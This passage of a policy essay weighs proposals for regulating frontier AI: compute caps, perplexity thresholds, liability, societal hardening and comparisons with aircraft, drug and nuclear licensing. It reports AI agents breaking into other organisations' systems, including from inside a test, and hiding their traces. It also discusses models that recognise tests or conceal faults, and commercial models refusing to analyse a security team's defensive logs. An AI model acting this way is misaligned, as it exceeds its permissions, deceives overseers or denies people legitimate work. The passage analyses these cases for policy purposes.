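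Much of the enforcement would happen in the chips. Their makers could build them to report their location, to connect only with chips on an approved list, and to stop after a licensed amount of computation. Aguirre says current chips already have the features needed for a first version, and that only a handful of large companies would have to cooperate to check compliance. But the United States and China would first each have to decide not to build superintelligence, and then agree on how to verify that the other had not built it.

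For AGI, he relies on liability as well as caps. A company that built such a system would have to pay for any harm it caused, even if nobody could prove the company had been careless, and in some cases its leaders could face criminal charges. A company could avoid this strict liability by showing that its system was weak, narrow, passive or reliably controllable. A judge could also halt work that endangered the public. Over time, regulators would add licences, and developers of the most capable systems would have to give quantitative safety guarantees before they began.

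Aguirre admits that computing power is only a proxy for capability, which is itself a proxy for risk. Unless the cap is quite low, he doubts that it would prevent AGI powerful enough to do serious damage. It would also lose its effect as methods improved. If developers could get the same performance from a third of the computation each year, then after three years the cap would have to fall from 10²⁷ to about 4 × 10²⁵ operations to hold capability where it was. Chips are also getting faster, so the cap would apply to ever smaller groups of machines, and eventually perhaps to single processors.

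### OpenAI's proposed thresholds

Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposes in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026) that developers compare their models by perplexity and use it to help set shared safety standards. Perplexity measures what training achieves instead of how much computation it uses. Using it would partly solve the problem that training methods keep improving, because more efficient training also improves the score.

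A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns a probability to each possible next token. Log-perplexity is the average of −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability the model assigned to the token that came next. Perplexity is *e* raised to the power of that average, and a lower perplexity means better prediction. Suppose the model assigned probabilities of 0.8, 0.5 and 0.25 to the three tokens that came next. Their negative logarithms are 0.22, 0.69 and 1.39, which average 0.77, so the perplexity is about 2.2. The model is about as uncertain as if it were choosing between 2.2 equally likely tokens.

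OpenAI has published its own scores on code that it kept out of training, according to The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric* (2026). The table converts these scores on the usual assumption that the logarithms are natural.

| Log-perplexity | Perplexity | Average (geometric mean) probability of the right token | Abilities that OpenAI reports or expects |
|---|---|---|---|
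| 0.99 | 2.7 | 37% | Fluent conversation (GPT-3.5) |
| 0.91 | 2.5 | 40% | Useful step-by-step reasoning (GPT-4) |
| 0.76 | 2.1 | 47% | Answers to open problems in mathematics |
| 0.68 to 0.70 | 2.0 | 50% | Further major abilities, as yet unknown |

The differences look small, but Pachocki argues that new abilities have come with them, often ones nobody predicted. He also expects AI to speed up research into training. According to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits*, he thinks this could bring a rapid series of advances as soon as 2027, while the methods for checking a model's behaviour get less reliable. He therefore wants developers to agree on a level of capability that none of them will exceed until they can monitor their models better. For example, they might first have to find a successor to the current method of reading a model's chain of thought, the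 reasoning it writes out before it answers. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* notes that he set no first limit and no date.

Perplexity has weaknesses too, and Mint's *What is perplexity metric* lists several that Pachocki acknowledges. The most serious is that reasoning before answering makes a model much more capable without changing its perplexity. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, observes that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 have similar scores although they came out almost three years apart. Nearly all of OpenAI's progress in that time came from reasoning and later stages of training. A limit based on perplexity alone would have missed that progress, so Pachocki would combine perplexity with other measurements.

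Scores from different companies are also hard to compare, because companies divide text into tokens in different ways. Microsoft could report a comparable score of 0.819 for its MAI-2 Base model only because it uses the same tokens as OpenAI and had access to OpenAI's test data. And since that data is computer code, a model with little training in code could stay within the limit even if it were highly capable in biology. For now, the measure works better for tracking the progress of one company's models than for holding several companies to the same limit.

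Eight days after Pachocki's post, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, gave a broader reason for limits. They argue in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* that even a perfectly aligned AI might be beyond human control if it were vastly beyond human understanding. For example, if a company's directors had to approve an AI's plans but could no longer follow them, they could still reject a plan but would have no way of knowing when they should.

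Altman and Brockman propose limits on how far AI may surpass people. These limits could rise as safety techniques improve and people become more capable. A developer would have to show that it had sufficient safeguards before passing each capability threshold, and the test for the first threshold should be whether people can still monitor the model. They say they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender humanity's control over its future. They also call it imperative to keep building smarter AI.

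This is a striking concession from people who run a leading AI company, but their proposal lacks detail. Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* notes that it gives governments no specific role and does not say where the first limit lies, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the agreement. Perplexity scores don't show where that limit should be either, because they compare models with one another and not with people.

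### Mowshowitz's reply to Amodei

Amodei claims that the right choices can make the risks very small. Mowshowitz thinks this claim rests on faith in "operational excellence", the belief that competent work and moderate caution are enough. He agrees that safeguards solve most of the problems with today's systems, but does not think they will do the same for systems smarter than people. He says the careful practices that Anthropic hopes its rivals will copy are still woefully inadequate, and that the company also encourages those rivals to build superintelligence sooner by competing at the frontier.

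In *AI #197*, Mowshowitz writes that there is no reason to think anyone could align a superintelligence. Even if someone did, he expects strong pressure to hand decisions over to it, and he has seen no good plan for resisting that pressure. Suppose one bank lets an AI trade immediately, while another waits for a person to approve each trade. The second bank loses money until it drops the approvals. Careful work by the AI's developer would not remove this pressure, because it comes from competition among the AI's users.

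Amodei has promised that Anthropic would stop if it could no longer build AI safely, but Mowshowitz finds no explanation of how the company would know that it couldn't. A model that concealed its faults would look safe to the people deciding whether to stop.

None of this proves that careful practice must fail. But because a failure could be catastrophic, it should be up to the people building these systems to show that practices that work on today's models will still work on models smarter than the people checking them.

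### Objections to a halt

Amodei calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable". One of his worries is that authoritarian states could develop powerful AI first. If only careful countries halted, the others would take the lead. Open-weight models raise a similar problem within a country. OpenAI makes a similar complaint about companies, because it stopped training its most capable models in September without knowing whether its rivals were keeping to comparable standards.

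Aguirre replies that a halt is easier to enforce than it sounds, because frontier AI needs enormous numbers of chips that are very hard to make. This is a good argument against the claim that limits would require watching everyone's computer, but it is weaker when applied to a government that already owns many chips and can afford to train in secret. Aguirre expects caps to become harder to maintain as hardware gets cheaper, so they would provide time to learn how to control these systems and to decide whether to build them. Mowshowitz thinks that America's lead over China is larger than Amodei suggests, and that there are ways to manage the risk of China catching up.

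A halt would also delay real benefits. Altman and Brockman mention scientific discoveries, treatments for disease and better defence against cyberattacks. Aguirre's plan would keep some of these, because narrow systems, such as one built only to design drugs, would face lighter rules. Whether it is worth delaying the rest depends on how much safer the delay makes people. Suppose more capable AI would prevent five million deaths a year, and a halt put it off by five years. Then 25 million people would die whom AI would have saved. To save that many lives on average, among the roughly 8 billion people alive, the halt would have to lower the chance of human extinction by 0.3 percentage points. Many people who fear superintelligence think the reduction would be far greater, but it could be zero if someone evaded the halt.

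Mowshowitz wants Amodei to answer the writer Scott Alexander's question of whether an indefinite pause would be desirable if every relevant party joined it. If Amodei said yes, the remaining disagreement would be about verification, and better controls on chips might settle it. Mowshowitz suspects that Amodei would oppose even a pause that nobody could evade, because he values what AI could do and believes that Anthropic can build it safely.

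## The case for hardening society instead of restricting models

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, would rather strengthen whatever an attacker has to get past, such as email systems, hospital networks and the suppliers of laboratory materials, than place most controls on the model and its developer. Those defences work whichever model the attacker uses, and even if the attacker uses none. Amodei and the people who want a halt would both place limits on the model and its developer, though they disagree about how strict those limits should be.

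*AI as Normal Technology*, an essay that the Knight First Amendment Institute published in April 2025, sets out this view. The essay uses "normal" to group AI with electricity, the car and the internet, not to call it unimportant, as the journalist Derek Thompson (2026) explains in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*.

### Why the model is a poor place for controls

Narayanan and Kapoor's main example is phishing, in which an attacker tricks someone into giving away a password. The attacker uses AI to read social media profiles, pick out employees who have revealed a lot about themselves, and write each of them a personal message. Each request to the model looks innocent on its own, and a marketing department might ask for the same persuasive email. Only the attacker's own program connects the requests, and the model has no access to that program.

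Training the model to refuse such requests would keep the email from the attacker but also deprive honest users of a useful tool. The developer could give the model more information about each user, such as their web search history, to help it tell the two apart. But this would break a basic rule of computer security, that a program should have only the access it needs, and would give thieves a new store of private data to steal. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that the main defences should be filters on incoming mail, browsers that block malicious sites, operating systems that prevent unauthorised access, and staff training.

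This argument is strong for phishing and for much of cybersecurity, where attackers and defenders do nearly the same work. It is weaker for biological weapons. Very few people have a good reason to ask how to make a pathogen spread more easily, so a filter that blocks the question inconveniences hardly anyone. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that refusals deter casual attackers but object to relying on refusals to stop determined ones.

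They also think that restricting AI to a few companies creates new dangers. They call such policies "nonproliferation", by analogy with nuclear weapons. Examples include requiring licences to build powerful models and banning open-weight ones. If thousands of products depend on the same model, one flaw exposes all of them, as when computer worms spread through the many machines running Microsoft Windows in the 2000s. Only the staff of those few companies would have the access that some safety research requires. And if somebody stole the model's weights, or found a much cheaper way to train a similar model, the restriction would fail all at once, and society would be unprepared because it had relied on the restriction.

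Narayanan and Kapoor call a catastrophic loss of control of AI a speculative risk, meaning that nobody yet knows whether the true risk is zero. They compare it to an asteroid that astronomers in early 2025 gave a 2 per cent chance of hitting the Earth in 2032. Further measurements settled whether it was on course to hit. Nobody has such measurements for AI, or a record of similar cases, so Narayanan and Kapoor think that estimates of the chance of catastrophe have no sound basis and that policymakers should not use them to weigh costs and benefits. They add that a government should not restrict people's freedom because of a controversial belief that reasonable people can reject.

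However, a government that imposes no limits also makes a bet, namely that the risk is small enough to accept. Narayanan and Kapoor's best answer is to choose policies that help, or at least do no harm, whoever turns out to be right. Better defences for hospitals easily meet that standard, but requiring a licence to train models meets it only if the drawbacks are small.

Thompson draws a different conclusion from the same uncertainty. He argues that AI is abnormal because it develops dangerous abilities that even its developers did not foresee, and that this justifies letting the government keep some products off the market. Narayanan and Kapoor reply in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* that society has absorbed such jumps in capability before. For years, free programs have found software flaws on a scale no human could match, and defenders benefited because they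 had deeper access to their own systems. But Narayanan and Kapoor also admit that attackers had the advantage for a time when computer worms first appeared, and that teenagers brought down major websites. A similar period would do far more damage if attackers could use it to shut down power grids.

### What the incidents of 2026 changed

In September 2026, after agents belonging to OpenAI and Anthropic had broken into other organisations' systems, Narayanan and Kapoor published *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss of control incidents*. In it they concede that they had paid too little attention to dangers that arise while a company is still developing and testing a model, and had been too confident that companies would take basic precautions. They also admit that they had underestimated how quickly AI could improve in a single field such as cybersecurity.

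They now put more weight on AI control, meaning measures outside the model that limit what an agent can do, such as cutting off its internet access. They think control methods that already existed would have prevented the Hugging Face incident, but OpenAI did not use them. They want more research, usable tools and standards for how companies organise their safety work, because more capable agents will need better methods. They also want the law to make clear that a company is liable for what its agents do.

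This is a considerable shift from the original essay, which predicted that market forces would in many cases give companies enough reason to prevent accidents, with regulation filling the gaps. The new essay calls for rules on how AI companies run themselves and presents them as a way to "pace the frontier", in Amodei's phrase. The remaining disagreement is largely about whether a government should be able to block a model before anyone has been harmed.

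They also find the incidents somewhat reassuring. The agents hid their traces badly, and the public reacted fiercely to fairly small harms, so people had a warning well before a catastrophe. This supports their belief that problems will grow gradually enough for society to respond. But a company can only react to misbehaviour that somebody notices, and people notice clumsy agents first.

### Ball's objection to a drug-style licence

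Dean Ball, in *No to laissez-faire on AI, yes to a light touch*, accepts that AI needs some special rules but opposes licensing it like medicines. Ball, who helped write the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, published the article in April 2026, soon after Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview. He argues that the risks of a general-purpose technology are too varied for any single agency to deal with, and that a licence would put too much power in one place, where both the AI industry and its opponents would try to influence decisions. The White House took a similar position. Sriram Krishnan, its senior AI adviser until the end of June, said "there will not be an FDA for AI", referring to the American drug regulator, TechCentral reports.

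Ball's first objection applies to an agency that judges a model as a whole, as a drug regulator judges a medicine. It is weaker against Anthropic's June proposal, which covered only four dangers. An agency that tested only for those dangers could leave bad medical advice to health regulators and biased hiring to the courts. His worry about power is harder to answer, especially after the suspension of Claude Fable 5.

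Ball wants a national transparency standard and government testing for threats to national security, rather than a licence. A network of private organisations, such as METR and Apollo Research, which already evaluate frontier models, would inspect the largest developers and verify their claims about safeguards. Ball does not say what should happen when an inspector finds that a company's claims are false.

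In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Dave Karpf (2026), who studies political communication, doubts that private inspectors would stay independent. He was writing about Amodei's embedded evaluators, but his point also applies to Ball's plan. Anthropic advertises junior jobs at around $400,000 a year. An evaluator with the same skills who earns a fifth as much will sooner or later apply for one, and might hesitate to annoy a future employer. If the company pays the evaluator just as well, it becomes its inspector's client, as Enron was a client of the accounting firm Arthur Andersen. Karpf argues that bank supervision works because the government requires it and can impose heavy fines. A public body could choose the inspectors and pay them from a levy on the industry. Inspectors would then no longer be paid by the company they inspect, but they might still hope to work there.

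### Hardening against cyberattack

Hardening a computer system mostly means finding its flaws before an attacker does and repairing them. The software's maintainers write and test a fix, called a patch, which every organisation that uses the software then has to install. AI can greatly speed up the search for flaws and may help write the patch. But installation depends on people, who may be afraid of disrupting a hospital or a factory, or may not know that they run the software.

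Installing a patch promptly can decide whether an attack succeeds. Microsoft released a patch for a serious flaw in Windows in March 2017. Two months later, the WannaCry worm used that flaw to disable computers around the world whose owners had not installed the patch, including many in British hospitals. Releasing a patch can also help attackers for a while, because they can compare the old code with the new to find the flaw. AI makes that comparison faster, so organisations will have less time to install each patch.

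Narayanan and Kapoor propose using AI to run test attacks on the computer systems of schools, hospitals, power grids and small businesses, most of which can't afford their own experts, and to fix the flaws it finds. They would also extend bug bounties, which pay people to report flaws, beyond technology companies' products. Some of this could begin within weeks. But the United States has about 6,000 hospitals and roughly 50,000 community water systems, and some of their equipment is too old to patch and would take years to replace.

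An accident can push society to harden its defenses faster. In 1988 a graduate student named Robert Morris released a program meant to measure the size of the internet, but a bug made it disable about 6,000 machines, roughly a tenth of those connected. Silicon Prairies' *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Are a Normal Accident* argues that this accident led institutions to prepare for deliberate attacks, and that the Hugging Face incident could do the same. The American government did fund a national response team within weeks of the Morris worm. But hardly anything essential ran on the internet then, which made it easier to learn from an accident.

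### Why defence is slower in biology

An attacker who wants a biological weapon needs materials, specialised equipment and practical laboratory skill as well as advice, and each of these gives society a chance to stop him. Companies that make DNA to order can compare every requested sequence with those of known pathogens and check who the customer is. A computer can make the comparison quickly, but getting every supplier to do it takes much longer, and until they all do, a customer rejected by one company can try another. An attacker might also split an order among several companies, or use AI to design a dangerous sequence that doesn't resemble that of any known pathogen.

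Narayanan and Kapoor therefore suggest asking trusted experts to use AI to try to get past these checks, so that suppliers can find the gaps. They also propose tracking access to dangerous materials and using AI to judge which new compounds are riskiest. Writing a better screening rule might take months, but making it binding in every country with DNA suppliers could take many years.

If the attacker succeeds, disease surveillance can detect the outbreak early, when it is much easier to contain. Hospitals report unusual illnesses, and laboratories test sewage for pathogens. If infections double every three days, an outbreak detected 15 days earlier has one thirty-second as many cases. That advantage lasts only if health authorities can act at once, with tests, protective equipment and places to isolate the sick.

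Vaccines are the final defence and the slowest. A software company can test a patch on spare computers as often as it likes and copy it to millions of machines in a day, but showing that a vaccine is safe in people takes months, and somebody must then make and deliver every dose. In January 2020, scientists published the genome of the virus that causes Covid-19. Despite extraordinary effort and spending, Britain did not authorise the first vaccine to have passed a large trial until December, and most of the world waited longer. Restoring a backup can often undo damage to a computer, but people have no similar way to reverse an infection.

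Attackers are slower too, because growing and spreading a pathogen takes far longer than copying a computer program. Society therefore has more opportunities to stop a biological attack before it begins, but fewer ways to recover from one that succeeds. This makes limits on what models reveal about weapons easier to justify in biology than in cybersecurity, at least until screening is much more complete.

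Narayanan and Kapoor argue that bioterrorism is no more an AI risk than an internet risk, because information about biological weapons is already easy to find online. This would be right if models only repeated what a search engine finds. But if they can also correct a novice's mistakes in the laboratory, they partly make up for the lack of practical skill that has so far held many attackers back.

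### Broad access as a defence

Tang Jie, founder of the Chinese developer Zhipu, makes the stronger claim that openness itself provides security. Business Standard's *Zhipu founder backs open-source AI as global security debate intensifies* describes a memo in which he told staff that real security comes from broad participation, sharing and oversight, not from technological barriers. His company had released its GLM-5.2 model in June 2026 for anyone to download and use commercially.

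Zhipu's best example is the Hugging Face incident. When Hugging Face's security team examined the attack, commercial models refused to process logs containing real attack code and passwords. The team instead ran GLM-5.2 on its own machines and analysed more than 17,000 records in hours, work that might have taken days. This is Zhipu's own account, reported in IT之家's *智谱：开源即模型可以被自主部署、随时调用，并真正掌握在使用者手中* (2026). The incident illustrates Narayanan and Kapoor's point about context, because a defender's evidence can look just like an attacker's request. The software developer Simon Willison also thinks that unequal access to models makes software harder to secure.

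But criminals can download the same model. According to CAISI (2026), the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, GLM-5.2 matches the cyber abilities of Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released four months earlier, and GLM-5.2's safeguards do not stop it from helping to develop working attacks. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reports that attackers no longer need to buy malicious models or stolen accounts from other criminals, because they can run GLM-5.2 themselves. It adds that many AI-written attacks seen so far are not very good.

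Equal access to a model does not help attackers and defenders equally. Hugging Face had a skilled security team ready to use the model, whereas a small water utility may have nobody. A criminal can adopt a new model the day it is released, without waiting for budget approval or training. Tang's claim therefore holds better for well-staffed organisations than for the weakly defended ones most at risk.

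Even Zhipu, a leading champion of openness, has since become more cautious and has evidently concluded that it matters who gets some abilities first. Inc. Russia reports that the company planned to hold back the weights of GLM-5.3 for up to two weeks to make the model less useful in attacks, and to reserve its most sensitive offensive abilities for verified users. The company also offered free security audits.

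### The charge of regulatory capture

Companies sometimes support regulation because it hurts their competitors more than themselves. Tom's Hardware reports in *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem* that Max von Thun, director of Open Markets Institute Europe, fears AI developers could form a "safety cartel". He thinks many of the developers' concerns are sincere, but that their commercial position is vulnerable. Mozilla estimated in September that the best open-weight models were just over four months behind the leading closed American ones, and they are often cheaper. Kristy Loke, who researches AI governance at King's College London, finds it suspicious that American companies are calling for a slower pace just as Chinese rivals undercut their prices.

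Karpf also grants that Amodei is sincere, but argues that each of his September proposals benefits Anthropic, which was preparing to sell shares to the public. Karpf wants public authorities, not the industry, to set the rules, and suggests that the Federal Trade Commission could already be much tougher on AI companies. He goes too far in saying that Amodei wants the industry to regulate itself, since Amodei had asked in June for the government to have the power to block models. But Karpf's distrust of company-written rules looks reasonable given Anthropic's later draft bill, which would have let evaluators certify themselves.

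A company's commercial interest in a rule doesn't show whether the rule would reduce the risk. A company can profit from a good rule, as a maker of safe cars may profit from a crash test that its rivals fail. Almost everyone in this debate has a commercial interest, including opponents of limits. Zhipu gains users by giving its models away, and Ball, whose article predates the job, had become a vice president at OpenAI by August, according to Silicon Prairies.

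The charge is more useful as a reason to check who bears the cost of a rule. If compliance costs every developer $10 million a year, that is 2 per cent of revenue for a company that earns $500 million, but only 0.02 per cent for one that earns $50 billion. The revenue thresholds in California's SB 53 and Anthropic's June proposal spare the smallest firms these costs. Companies just above the thresholds get less relief, and might merge with a larger rival or deliberately stay small.

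Users can strip the refusals from an open-weight model once they download it, so a test that gives credit for refusals would put open-weight developers at a disadvantage to companies that keep their models on their own servers. That may be justified if those refusals prevent attacks. It would still reduce competition, so a regulator should have to show that the gain in safety is worth it, and the companies that benefit shouldn't make that decision.

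### Why hardening needs time

Most people who want limits on models also want better defences. In September, Kanishka Narayan, the British minister for AI, called testing "good but clearly insufficient" and said countries must harden their defences (Stan, 2026, *Kanishka Narayan says countries must harden their defences against AI*). Hospitals cannot replace their computers quickly, so a limit that delays attackers makes hardening more effective, especially if defenders get the model early.

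Narayanan and Kapoor accept part of this reply. They say that testing before release, if done well, could give defenders more time to prepare. But they expect restrictions to gain a few months at most before similar abilities become widely available. They also worry that politicians will treat restrictions as the solution, because it is easier to give orders to a handful of AI companies than to fund and coordinate thousands of hospitals, utilities and local agencies. They admit that the American government has so far done little of this funding and coordination.

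Restricting models can either help or hinder efforts to harden society. Delaying a model's release for 60 days helps if software companies use the time to repair the flaws it has found. A permanent ban on open-weight models would take away a tool that some defenders use, as Hugging Face did. Narayanan and Kapoor also recognise that open release could make a superintelligent AI harder to contain, if anyone ever built one. They would cautiously encourage open release for now and be ready to change course. But nobody could recall the models already released by then, so governments would need to notice the danger early.

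## What comparisons with aircraft, medicines and nuclear material show

Supporters of compulsory testing often point to aircraft and medicines, which companies may not sell until a regulator approves them. People who expect AI to become more dangerous than aircraft or medicines point to nuclear weapons. AI Now Institute's *Why an Independent Agency and Why the FDA* quotes a paper by Markus Anderljung and colleagues, who note that licences are common in air travel, power generation, drug manufacturing and banking. This fairly answers anyone who thinks it outrageous to require a licence for a dangerous product, but it doesn't show whether a licence would make AI safer. That depends on why licences work elsewhere.

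### Aircraft

Amodei wrote in June that the best analogy for AI, at least for now, was with cars, aeroplanes and drugs. He wanted AI regulation modelled on agencies like the Federal Aviation Administration. All three products can kill many people if they are badly designed, yet modern economies depend on them. The comparison therefore supports his claim that strict testing and a thriving industry can go together.

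A manufacturer that wants to sell a new airliner in the United States needs a type certificate, which approves the design. The company and the FAA agree on which rules apply and how the company will show it meets them. Engineers then overload the wings, analyse what happens when parts fail, and fly prototypes for months. Any failure that could destroy the aircraft must be extremely improbable, which in practice means no more than about once in a billion flight hours. Nobody can fly a prototype for a billion hours, so engineers estimate how often each part fails and combine the estimates. If two independent computers each fail once in 100,000 hours, both will fail in the same hour only about once in 10 billion hours.

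That calculation works only if the failures are independent. A developer that uses one copy of a model to write code and another to check it can't multiply the probabilities, because both copies may make the same mistake for the same reason.

Regulators also keep learning after an aircraft enters service. When one crashes, an independent body such as the National Transportation Safety Board investigates the cause to prevent another crash, not to assign blame. The FAA can then order every operator to make a repair. Since 1976, NASA has run a confidential programme where pilots report mistakes that hurt nobody, and the FAA generally waives penalties for honest mistakes reported promptly.

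Flying has become far safer. According to ScienceAlert's *Study Ranks Air Safety Records and There's Some Good News*, researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology found one death per 350,000 passenger boardings worldwide in 1968–1977 and one per 13.7 million in 2018–2022, a 39-fold improvement. New Mobility News' *IATA Safety Report 2025* (2026) reports one fatal accident per 3.5 million flights in 2012–2016 and one per 5.6 million in 2021–2025. Certification explains only part of this, since engines, navigation and pilot training also improved, but many of those improvements came from crash investigations.

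This way of learning is slow. The risk of death roughly halved every decade, whereas the length of the cyber tasks that AI models can complete has been doubling in months. Learning this way also requires accidents, and each must be small enough for the industry to survive and study. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, doubt that AI developers can rely on this, because some of the possible harms would be irreversible or global.

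Even in aviation, showing that a failure rate is low takes an enormous amount of experience. IATA (2026), the airlines' trade association, counted one fatal accident in 2023, seven in 2024 and eight in 2025, when airlines made 38.7 million flights. With so few accidents, one year's count is weak evidence of a trend. If the chance of a fatal accident on each flight is *p*, the chance of *n* flights without one is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which falls to 5 per cent when *n* is about 3/*p*. To show with 95 per cent confidence that fatal accidents happen less than once in 5.6 million flights, an airline would therefore need about 17 million flights without one.

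By the same arithmetic, an AI developer whose model completes 1,000 test tasks without a disaster can conclude only that disasters occur in fewer than about 3 in 1,000 tasks. A popular model may carry out millions of tasks a day, so even a much lower rate could mean frequent disasters. The calculation also assumes that the tests are a fair sample of what the model will do in use.

Aircraft certification also deals with accidents rather than malice, as the Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers, points out in its report on safety frameworks. The airliners that hijackers flew into the World Trade Center in 2001 had valid certificates. Governments responded by requiring stronger cockpit doors and stricter passenger screening, which changed both the aircraft and the security around them.

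### The Boeing 737 MAX

In October 2018 a Boeing 737 MAX crashed off Indonesia, and in March 2019 another crashed in Ethiopia. The two accidents killed 346 people. Boeing had added software called MCAS to make the aircraft handle like earlier 737s. On both flights MCAS received a false reading from a single sensor and repeatedly pushed the nose down until the pilots lost control.

The FAA does not have enough staff to check every part of a new airliner, so it lets some of the manufacturer's own employees approve work on its behalf. Boeing made MCAS much more powerful late in development, and important FAA officials did not know. Boeing had also classed an MCAS failure as less than catastrophic, which allowed the system to rely on one sensor. The company assumed that pilots would react within seconds, but investigators for a House committee found that one of its test pilots had taken more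 than ten seconds in a simulator and had considered the result catastrophic.

After the first crash, FAA analysts estimated that, without a fix, the MAX might suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet. The agency warned pilots but let them keep flying the aircraft while Boeing worked on the software. The second crash came less than five months after the first, and the FAA grounded the MAX only after most other countries had done so.

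Delegated testing would be even riskier under Anthropic's draft bill, which would let evaluators certify themselves. Boeing's employees had detailed rules to apply and an agency with decades of experience overseeing them. AI evaluators would have much less guidance, and so more room to resolve doubts in a client's favor. Regulators may also be slow to use their powers. After the first crash, the FAA delayed withdrawing the aircraft even though it had the authority to do so and an alarming estimate of the risk.

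### Medicines

Gary Marcus and others want AI systems to undergo a review like that for new drugs. In May 2026 Kevin Hassett, director of the White House National Economic Council, said the administration was considering an order that would require advanced AI to be "proven safe" before release. He compared this to review by the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), as Center for Data Innovation's *Pre-Approval for AI Models Would Slow Innovation Without Improving Safety* (2026) reports. The White House soon softened its position, and the order it issued in June was voluntary.

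*An FDA for AI?* (Carpenter and Ezell, 2024) describes how a new drug is reviewed. The company tests the drug on animals and then gives it to a small group of healthy volunteers, mainly to look for toxic effects. It then runs larger trials in patients to find out whether the drug works and what harm it does. The company submits all the results to the regulator, which decides whether to allow the drug on the market. After approval, the regulator can still demand more trials, change the label or withdraw the drug.

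Drug trials and the regulator's power to refuse approval reinforce each other. A company runs more careful trials than it otherwise would, because it can't sell the drug without them and because it wants the regulator to trust it when it seeks approval for its next drug. Frontier developers release new models far more often than drug companies release new medicines, so they would have at least as much reason to keep a regulator's trust.

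Much of the American system of drug regulation dates from the thalidomide disaster, which the United States largely escaped. In the late 1950s and early 1960s, doctors in dozens of countries gave the sedative to pregnant women, and more than 10,000 children were born with severe defects. Under American law at the time, a company could start selling a drug if the FDA did not object within 60 days. Frances Kelsey, the FDA's reviewer, kept thalidomide off the market by repeatedly finding the application incomplete, which restarted the 60 days. In 1962 Congress required companies to wait for the FDA's approval and to prove in controlled trials that a new drug worked.

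Kelsey doubted that thalidomide was safe but had no proof that it was dangerous. For AI too, it matters who the rules say must act when there are doubts but no proof. The MONITOR Act would give a regulator the power Kelsey had to withhold approval. But Anthropic's draft bill sets a standard of imminent danger, which she could hardly have met.

Strict approval can also do harm, because patients suffer when a useful drug arrives late or never. In 1973 the economist Sam Peltzman found that companies had introduced over 40 new drugs a year on average before the 1962 law and about 16 a year after it, and he blamed the law for the fall. He found little sign that it had kept more ineffective drugs off the market, and concluded that consumers had lost on balance.

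Other researchers disputed how much of the fall the law had caused, since the number of new drugs had begun to fall before 1962. In 1978 Henry Grabowski, John Vernon and Lacy Glenn Thomas compared the United States with Britain, where the rules were looser. During the 1960s, the number of new drugs for a given amount of research spending fell about sixfold in the United States and about threefold in Britain. Much of the decline therefore had other causes, though the three economists still thought the law had roughly doubled the cost of a new drug. The FDA argued that the decline was mostly in minor variations on existing medicines.

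Peltzman's general warning holds despite this dispute. The public blames regulators for approving harmful drugs but seldom for delaying good ones, because nobody can identify the patients whom earlier approval would have saved.

For AI, this loss would depend mainly on how long the tests took. Amodei says a drug typically takes seven or eight years to get through regulation. Most of the proposals for AI models involve waits of 30 to 90 days. If the waits stayed that short, the loss would be much smaller than in medicine, but a regulator that did not trust its tests might keep asking for more.

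A formal approval process may also offer some protection against the arbitrary decisions that critics of the Fable 5 order feared. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, says established procedures provide due process and fairly predictable outcomes, and that the White House's ad hoc vetting of AI models lacks both.

### Where the comparison with medicines fails

Every pill of an approved drug contains the same molecule, so doctors can combine the experience of thousands of patients. By contrast, an AI model's developer can update it, a customer can train it further on their own data, and either can connect it to new tools. Carpenter and Ezell point out that a regulator would have to decide when a change makes a new product that needs its own approval. Regulators might also learn little about one version from an incident with another.

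Drug regulators also know most of what can go wrong. Many drugs damage the liver, for example, and researchers have good ways to measure that damage and estimate how often it occurs. Nobody has a comparable list of what can go wrong with AI. Carpenter and Ezell warn that testers tend to study dangers they have already imagined. The stress tests that banks ran before the 2008 financial crisis, for instance, didn't include a severe enough fall in house prices.

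The comparison with medicines can even make weak rules look strict. The FDA can stop a trial before the first volunteer takes an experimental drug. Yet an October opinion piece in Observer argues that AI companies, like drug companies, should experiment freely in their laboratories and face thorough tests only before wide release. An unreleased model can also do more harm than an abandoned drug. A thief could copy the model, and OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face from inside a test.

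Even the FDA has trouble getting companies to finish tests once a drug is on sale. Carpenter and Ezell cite a study of drugs approved in 2008. Five years later, companies had completed 26 of the 85 further trials they had promised. A regulator that approved an AI model on the promise of later tests would have even less time to wait for them, because a newer model would probably replace the approved one within a year.

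### Volkswagen and products built to pass a test

Unlike a pill, a product that contains software can sometimes detect when it is being tested. For about six years, Volkswagen sold diesel cars in the United States with software that detected official emissions tests, partly by monitoring the steering wheel, which hardly moves when a car is running on a test bench. The software kept pollution low during a test but let some cars emit up to 40 times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides on the road. About 11 million cars worldwide had software of this kind.

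Researchers at West Virginia University found the problem by attaching instruments to a few cars and driving them on ordinary roads. Repeating the official test would never have exposed Volkswagen's deception, because a car that passed once would pass every time. Regulators demanded an explanation, and the company admitted the deception in September 2015. The European Union later added road tests to its own rules.

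Unannounced tests in realistic conditions are therefore a good idea for AI too, but they would be harder to design. Volkswagen's engineers deliberately programmed the deception, so investigators could question them and search the code. Some AI models can already recognise tests, and training might teach a model to behave better in them without anyone at the company intending it. Investigators would then have no culprit to question and no obvious piece of code to find.

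### Nuclear material

Sam Altman has suggested an AI version of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which licenses American reactors. António Guterres, the United Nations secretary-general, proposed an AI equivalent of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose inspectors check that countries do not divert nuclear material to weapons. Klyman and Piliero (2024), in *AI and the A-bomb*, report both proposals but think the differences between AI and nuclear technology matter more than the similarities.

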